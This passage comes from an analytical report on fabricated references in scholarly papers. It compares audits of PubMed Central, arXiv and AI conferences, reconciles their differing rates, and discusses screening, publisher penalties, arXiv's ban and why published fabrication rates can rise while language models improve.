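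If the rate of 65 in 4,000 publications (1.6%) is typical, more than 110,000 of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications from 2025 contain an invalid reference. Accounting only for sampling error, the range is about 86,000 to 141,000.

The journalists checked only 100 publications, which adds more uncertainty than the sampling does. The software found some risk in a few hundred unchecked others. If there were 300 of these and a fifth contained an invalid reference, the total would nearly double. Smaller publishers, which the sample left out, also have fewer resources for checking references. But the analysis has no comparison group from before ChatGPT, so some of the 65 publications may contain phantom references that people produced without a language model. Grounded AI's co-founder Nick Morley says the faults from 2025 differ from those his team saw before language models became widespread.

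### A twentyfold disagreement

For PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025 alone. That is twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. To compare the rates, the Lancet figure has to be converted from papers to references. The Lancet audit checked an average of 39.3 references per paper, so its rate for the last quarter of 2025 is:

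51.3 / (10,000 × 39.3) = 0.013% of references

Zhao and colleagues found 0.27%, which is about 20 times higher. The next table puts the three studies in the same units, on the assumption that PubMed Central's open-access collection gains about 65,700 papers a month, the average in the Lancet audit.

| Measure | Zhao and colleagues, PubMed Central | Topaz and colleagues | Nature and Grounded AI |
|---|---|---|---|
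| Fabricated share of references | 0.27% (August 2025) | 0.013% (late 2025) | – |
| Fabricated references per 10,000 papers | About 1,240 (August 2025) | 51.3 (late 2025) | – |
| Share of papers affected | At least 1.4% | 0.22% (2025) | 1.6% (2025) |

The 1.4% is the increase in the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match. The increase for all papers with an unmatched reference was somewhat larger, which puts it close to Nature's figure, even though the two studies used different methods and Nature's sample covered all subjects. The Lancet figure is about one-seventh of Nature's.

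Badalova and Mayr describe the designs of the Zhao and Lancet studies side by side and treat the results as mutually supporting. This is fair for the trend, since both studies found a steep increase, but Badalova and Mayr do not mention how far apart the rates are.

### Testing the explanations

An excess of 0.27% and a count of 8,140 imply about 3 million references in the month. The sample contains fewer than 300,000 a month, so Zhao and colleagues must have multiplied their count by ten to scale it up. This scaling looks right, because the papers in the Lancet audit contain about 3.3 million references a month. The original count would have been about 800, which is large enough to keep the sampling error far below a factor of 20.

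If parsing drift explained the whole gap, about 95% of the excess references would be real works that the software had failed to match, and the students would have found few fabrications. But in every collection, they judged more than 40% of the unmatched references to be fabricated.

The Lancet audit and Zhao and colleagues differ in how strictly they flag references. The Lancet audit classed "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID" as an error rather than a fabrication, because it corresponds to a real article with a much longer title. Zhao and colleagues' title rule would reject this reference unless Google Scholar found it. But people shortened titles before 2022 too, so the background rate already includes most such cases. If language models reword real titles more often than people do, the excess over that rate will include some of those references, but the students' check limits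 how many. The Lancet filters may also have discarded some real fabrications, and nobody has measured how many.

Google Scholar adds an entry marked "[CITATION]" for a work it finds only in other papers' reference lists, so a fabricated reference can produce its own record. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay (2025) traced one nonexistent work to papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and warned that these entries can spread false references.

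To guard against this, Zhao and colleagues accepted such an entry only if at least three papers cited the work. They also found that entries with no identifiable publication behind them had increased steeply since 2024. If the Lancet audit accepted entries with a single citation, a fabricated reference could have passed as real because the paper containing it counted as that citation. This might explain a substantial part of the gap, but there are no figures to test it.

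The main cause is probably that the Lancet audit checked only references with a PMID. An invented article has no PMID of its own, so the audit would have checked a reference to one only if the author or the model supplied a false number, or a publisher's software attached the number of a similar article. Any other invented reference would be among the 23% that the audit left out. According to the letter, these are mostly websites, books and other material that PubMed does not index, but invented articles would be among them too.

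A reader made this argument in a comment on the Retraction Watch article, noting that few journals ask authors for PMIDs. The reader also found more than 300 suspicious articles by searching for references that credit both "Doe J" and "Smith J". One of these articles, in a materials science journal outside PubMed Central, had at least nine references that appeared to be fabricated, each with a DOI that did not resolve.

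According to the Lancet letter, the audit kept only references with a PMID, and Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) lists the exclusion of other references among the audit's limitations. Badalova and Mayr instead write that the audit accepted references with either a DOI or a PMID, which would weaken this explanation.

This explanation is numerically plausible. The audit left out about 760,000 references a month. If just over 1% of them were fabricated, that would account for the difference between the two monthly counts, and about 4% of fabricated references in PubMed Central would have a PMID.

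This would also explain why the gap is smaller for papers than for references. Suppose that 2% of papers contain six fabricated references each, which comes to 1,200 per 10,000 papers, and that each fabrication has a 4% chance of carrying a PMID. The chance that an affected paper has at least one with a PMID is:

1 − 0.96⁶ = 22%

The Lancet method would then flag 0.43% of all papers, or one in 230, usually for a single fabricated reference. The actual figure for early 2026 was one in 277, and 91% of the flagged papers had only one or two.

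Real PMIDs are less evenly spread than in this example. CIDRAP describes a paper on urinary surgery in which 60% of the 30 references with a PMID were fabricated. The calculation therefore shows that the two audits can be reconciled, but not that missing PMIDs explain the whole gap. Counting how many of the unmatched references in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample have a PMID would test this directly, but no one seems to have published that figure.

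The estimate by Zhao and colleagues is probably much closer than the Lancet count to the true number of fabricated references in PubMed Central. The Lancet count is better treated as a minimum, but it identifies specific papers that journals can correct.

Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews, told Retraction Watch that the Lancet letter reporting the audit gave too little detail about its methods. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, called the analysis "simplistic" because it did not separate references that matter to a paper's conclusions from incidental ones.

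Neither team appears to have published a correction or a revised count. preLights' *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a commentary from 13 November, still gives the original total of 146,932.

### When the rise began and whether it has continued

Both large audits found that fabricated references increased most sharply from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz and colleagues attribute the delay to publication time, since a biomedical paper typically appears 100 to 200 days after submission. That time is too short to explain most of the delay, because a paper submitted in early 2023 could have appeared by that autumn. The rise on arXiv also began in mid-2024, even though papers can be posted there without waiting for peer review.

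Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors first used language models for writing, and for references only once the models gained search and research tools. This fits the timing, but working search tools usually reduce fabrication, so the use of models for references would have had to grow fast enough to outweigh that improvement. On arXiv, the subfields with the most signs of AI writing also have more unmatched references, which supports a link with language models but does not explain the delay. The Lancet letter mentions two other possible contributors: paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent papers, and changes in which journals PubMed Central includes.

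The trend after 2025 is less clear. The Lancet letter describes the fabrication rate as accelerating, but the rate rose by only 11% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first seven weeks of 2026. At its average pace since 2023, it would have risen by about 25%. Seven weeks of papers are too few to show whether growth had slowed.

The more recent evidence is limited. *Testing Our Foundations*, from September 2026, confirmed 30 fabricated references in 14 computing-education papers. The SIGCSE Technical Symposium was the largest source, with fabricated references rising from 3 in its 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* of 28 November 2026 included a headline suggesting that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past", but the headline alone does not show that the rate has fallen.

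No large audit seems to cover papers published after 18 February 2026. With a delay of 100 to 200 days between submission and publication, authors would have submitted most of the newest papers in the Lancet audit in the summer or autumn of 2025. The published counts therefore cannot show whether models released in 2026 have reduced the number of fabricated references reaching print.

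## Which papers carry fabricated references, and what screening catches

Most papers with fabricated references contain only a few. In the four collections that Zhao and colleagues checked, papers with a few unmatched references became much more common between 2020 and 2025, while papers with mostly unmatched references stayed rare. Last authors, often the senior researchers, had published fewer papers by the end of 2022 on average if their paper contained unmatched references than if they wrote other papers in the same field and period. The last column of the table shows the difference.

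| Collection | Rise in papers with up to 10% unmatched | Rise in papers with 50% or more unmatched | Last author's earlier papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 3.6 points | 0.10 points | 62% fewer |
| bioRxiv | 1.5 points | 0.17 points | 63% fewer |
| SSRN | 7.4 points | 2.0 points | 73% fewer |
| PubMed Central | 1.4 points | 0.02 points | 27% fewer |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a few bad papers do not explain the rise. Their conclusion is clearly right for arXiv and PubMed Central but less certain for SSRN. If all SSRN reference lists were equally long, the extra papers with at least half their references unmatched would account for 1 percentage point or more of the 1.91% excess.

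### Fields and authors

Social science and computer science had the highest rates. The social science rate comes from SSRN; the rates for computer science, mathematics and physics come from arXiv; and those for medicine, biology and environmental science come from PubMed Central. The gap between social science and medicine therefore partly reflects the difference between unreviewed preprints and journal articles. Computer science and physics are easier to compare because both rates come from arXiv.

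Zhao and colleagues estimated the use of AI in writing across arXiv's subfields from the wording of abstracts, and found that subfields with more AI use had higher rates of fabricated references. The correlation is 0.44, so differences in estimated AI use account for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. Individual papers with more signs of AI writing also had higher rates. Some of this association could arise because fast-growing subfields attract both newcomers and heavy users of AI.

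Papers by one author or a small team had higher rates of fabricated references than papers by large teams. Authors new to a field are less likely to notice that a cited work is unfamiliar, and a small team has fewer people to check the references. By 2025, authors whose papers contained fabricated references were publishing almost as much as the comparison group. The researchers suggest that language models have helped inexperienced or careless authors produce more papers. But people near the start of their careers in 2022 would probably have published more by 2025 anyway.

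Fabricated references also tend to credit well-known people. When the researchers could match a name in a fabricated reference to a real author, that author had on average 69% more publications than authors credited in comparable real references. Prolific authors may be easier to match, but the result fits the evidence that models recall famous work best.

### Reviews, publishers and paper mills

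In the Lancet audit, 16.7 of every 10,000 review articles contained a fabricated reference, compared with 10.6 of every 10,000 other papers, according to CIDRAP. Reviews usually cite many more works, so they have more chances to include a false one. If the reviews in the audit had at least 57% more references than the other papers, the share of their references that were fabricated may have been no higher.

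Authors may also use AI more when they write reviews. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, found that AI-generated text was more common in arXiv's review papers than in its other papers. But there were far more of the other papers, so almost six times as many of them were AI-generated. The Lancet figures similarly imply that only about a fifth of the affected papers were reviews.

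Topaz told Retraction Watch that fabricated references were concentrated among large open-access journals and publishers, but did not name them. One publisher's rate was more than 14 times that of the most selective journals. The audit covered only open-access articles, so it cannot show whether subscription journals have lower rates. In PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues found high rates in the lowest-impact tenth of journals and low rates in the highest-impact tenth. In between, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

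The concentration in certain journals could point to paper mills. CIDRAP describes one suspicious case in which the same two people were core co-authors of 11 papers in a single surgical journal in 2025. Those papers contained 15 fabricated references on subjects ranging from gene-editing diagnostics to gut bacteria. Mills do operate on a large scale. *Opening Pandora's box* (Pirelli, 2026) matched titles advertised for sale on social media to 2,062 papers in the proceedings of 366 conferences run by IEEE, an engineering society. At one conference, 23.5% of the papers matched.

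Even so, careless use of AI is more likely than paper mills to be the main cause of the rise. Mills were operating long before ChatGPT was released, and the share of unmatched references was stable then. The rate also rose on arXiv and bioRxiv, where a paid-for paper is probably worth less to its buyer than in a journal. Some mills also manipulate citations, and raising someone's citation count requires citing real papers.

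The two causes overlap, because a mill can use a language model to write its papers. Practical Neurology notes that the Lancet audit could not determine what caused any particular fabricated reference, and Naddaf and Quill report that the share coming from fabricated papers is unclear.

### Computer science conferences

Xu and colleagues checked 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. From 2020 to 2024, between 0.76% and 0.98% of each year's papers contained an invalid reference, with an average of 0.89%. In 2025, the share rose to 1.61%, or about 235 of 14,607 papers. At the earlier average, it would have been about 130.

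| Conference | Subject | Papers checked | Papers with an invalid reference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | AI | 20,387 | 308 | 1.51% |
| AAAI | AI | 13,821 | 86 | 0.62% |
| ICML | AI | 11,192 | 104 | 0.93% |
| IJCAI | AI | 5,535 | 51 | 0.92% |
| USENIX Security | Security | 1,915 | 11 | 0.57% |
| CCS | Security | 1,756 | 20 | 1.14% |
| S&P | Security | 1,073 | 6 | 0.56% |
| NDSS | Security | 702 | 18 | 2.56% |

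The overall share of affected papers is almost the same for AI (1.08%) and security (1.01%). NDSS has the highest rate, but it has only 18 affected papers, so the margin of error is more than a percentage point either way.

These shares include metadata errors as well as fabrications, and the errors account for 136 of the 739 invalid references. Untraceable works were cited in 486 papers (0.86%). Some of those references predate chatbots or spread when authors copied them from one another. The researchers attribute the jump in 2025 to AI agents that can write whole sections of a paper, but they did not test this.

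Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found a much steeper rise at three language-processing conferences. They extracted 741,656 references from 17,842 papers presented at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP in 2024 and 2025. Their software searched for each work cited as coming from arXiv or a conference in the field, and flagged 4,104 references with no close title match. The researchers then checked the flagged papers by hand, stopping at the first fabrication in each. They found at least one fabrication in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%).

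The most recent conference, EMNLP 2025, had 154 of these papers, or 3.7% of its total. Workshops, which are usually less selective, had a higher rate than the main conference, where 3.3% of papers were affected. Areas such as AI agents and language model efficiency had relatively high rates. The researchers suggest that new areas have trouble finding qualified reviewers.

The rate rose ninefold in Sakai and colleagues' audit but less than twofold in Xu and colleagues' audit, partly because the starting rates differed. Xu and colleagues checked references to all kinds of academic work, including old papers that authors have miscited for years. Sakai and colleagues checked mainly recent papers that are easy to find online, which left fewer old errors in the count. The absolute increases are closer, at 2.3 and 0.7 percentage points. The definitions also differed, since Sakai and colleagues counted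 a reference as fabricated if a similar paper existed but at least two key details were wrong.

The company GPTZero listed 100 hallucinated citations in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025, or about 1% of that year's papers if it checked them all. Fortune (2026) reports that a member of the company's machine-learning team reviewed every flagged citation, but at least one of the 100 was to a real paper with wrong details. GPTZero sells detection software, so it benefits when such problems attract attention.

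GPTZero also screened submissions to ICLR 2026, another leading AI conference. Naddaf and Quill report that it checked more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000, in about 1,000 manuscripts, for people to review. The organisers rejected manuscripts with confirmed hallucinations but would not say how many, so the screening does not yield a fabrication rate. The company describes its tool as more than 99% accurate, but wrongly flagging 1% of real citations would produce about 7,000 false alarms here.

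### From submission to the published version

Authors can catch fabricated references before they submit a paper, but some don't check their citations. In a survey of 94 researchers that Xu and colleagues published in early 2026, 39 said they copied ready-made reference entries without checking them. Of the 75 who used AI tools, 31 said they encountered hallucinated citations often or very often, and 13 said they cited papers suggested by AI without reading them.

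Reviewers offered little further protection. Of the 30 reviewers in the survey, 23 did not check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a fake one. The sample is small, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, but many reviewers clearly do not check thoroughly. When asked who was mainly responsible for accurate citations, 86 of the 94 respondents chose authors and three chose reviewers. Most respondents strongly supported automatic checks at submission.

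Volunteer moderators on arXiv review papers before they appear but do not systematically check references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of their references were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of fabricated references passed moderation, because rejected manuscripts contained only a small share of all references. Moderators probably rejected most of these manuscripts for faults other than fabricated references.

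Peer review also removes few of the fabricated references in papers that journals accept. The same researchers traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. The true share is lower if some of these references are to real works missing from the databases, because authors had no reason to remove those. For example, if half of the references were real and all of the real ones remained, about 71% of the fabricated ones would have survived. The 78.8% and 85.3% figures come from different archives, so multiplying them would not give an overall survival rate.

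Publishers' own figures suggest they catch much more. The head of Grounded AI told Naddaf and Quill that its software flags about ten times as many problematic citations in submissions as in published papers. Alison Johnston, an editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Checks at the publisher Frontiers flag possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts, but these include citations to retracted or irrelevant work, and some turn out to be harmless.

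These figures are compatible with the 85.3%, which covers only preprints that a journal eventually published. Suppose a journal's submissions contain 100 fabricated references, 88 of them in manuscripts it rejects. If 85% of the other 12 survive, about ten are published. The journal has kept out about 90% of the fabrications, almost entirely by rejecting whole papers. Researchers can also send a rejected paper to another journal, so its fabricated references may still appear elsewhere.

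False references usually go uncorrected after publication. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers flagged in the Lancet audit remained uncorrected, so publishers had acted on only about 45 of the 2,810. About three-quarters of the affected papers had appeared since the start of 2025, so many publishers had little time to act and may not have known about the problem. The low correction rate is therefore stronger evidence that nobody was checking than that publishers refused to respond.

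### Penalties and current rules

arXiv introduced a one-year ban in May 2026 for authors who submit unchecked AI output. A fabricated reference can be enough, and The Next Web reports that a section chair has to confirm the moderators' evidence. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed. After the ban, some authors must first get their work through peer review elsewhere before they can post it. Research integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on a large scale, as Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports.

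The number of submissions makes enforcement harder. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. In October 2026, arXiv limited each author to two new submissions a month and three active submissions at a time. It still received 42,000 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap restricts the most prolific authors but not the number of people submitting. One month is too short to judge its effect.

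Conferences have begun to reject papers for a single fabricated reference. The organisers of ICLR 2026 treat hallucinated references as a violation of the conference's code of ethics and reject affected papers without further review, but only after a person confirms the evidence. They can also reject papers submitted by reviewers whose reviews contain such references. The organisers of ACL 2026 checked the final versions of accepted papers and rejected more than 100 that cited nonexistent works. Those authors had to resubmit through the normal process.

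Sakai and colleagues had argued against automatic penalties earlier that year. They found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent ACL paper called "Distraction-based attack prompts", which an author could have imported without using AI. They recommended letting authors correct isolated mistakes and giving them checking tools before submission. The ACL organisers applied their rule whether a person or a model had produced the reference. An author who copied that Google Scholar entry presumably cited the paper without reading it, but one such reference is weaker evidence against the rest of the work than many fabricated ones.

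Naddaf and Quill report that Springer Nature withdraws submissions with hallucinated references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the errors neither affect the conclusions nor suggest wider misconduct. Wiley may ask authors to clarify minor issues. IOP Publishing uses Grounded AI's software to screen submissions to all the journals it owns.

Researchers also disagree about what should happen to published papers. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argue that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. Topaz told Retraction Watch that a correction may be fairer when one or two false references are incidental to the findings. His distinction makes sense for a laboratory study whose results don't depend on the reference, but it is harder to apply to a review, where the cited works are the evidence.

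Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, argue that an invented reference can count as fabricated data when it is used as data. US federal rules define fabrication as making up data or results, and a finding of misconduct requires that someone acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Suppose a review reports that five of 100 articles mention a particular side effect of a drug, but a model invented all five. Under their argument, the review's author has fabricated data, and has done so recklessly if they knew that models invent references and did not check. Resnik and Hosseini would not apply this to a false reference that only provides background, and they acknowledge that the idea is new and may seem to stretch the rules.

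### Why the published rate can rise while models improve

The rate of fabricated references in published papers is the share of references that authors take from models, times the fabrication rate among those references, times the share of fabrications that nobody catches. All the inputs in the example below are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
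| References taken from models (assumed) | 1% | 4% |
| Fabrication rate (assumed) | 40% | 15% |
| Share nobody catches (assumed) | 50% | 50% |
| Published rate | 0.20% | 0.30% |

The models' fabrication rate falls by more than half, but authors take four times as many references from them, so the published rate rises by 50%. To keep the published rate at 0.20%, the fabrication rate would have to drop to 10%, or checks would have to catch two-thirds of the fabrications. If the total number of published references also doubled, the number of fabricated ones would triple.

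Nobody has measured all three factors for the same group of papers. Researchers can estimate how many people use AI, but not how many references they take from it. Elicitation audits measure how often models fabricate references in response to the auditors' requests, but authors may use older or free models and ask for different things. The figures for arXiv and bioRxiv cover only what happens after submission, so they miss every false reference that an author notices and deletes before submitting.

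Authors may take more references from a model that rarely fabricates, and check fewer of them. The remaining fabrications may also be harder to find. Of the papers in which the software used by Sakai and colleagues flagged four or more references, 77% contained a confirmed fabrication. Only 5% of papers with a single flagged reference did, so screeners would have to check about 18 such papers to find one with a fabricated reference.
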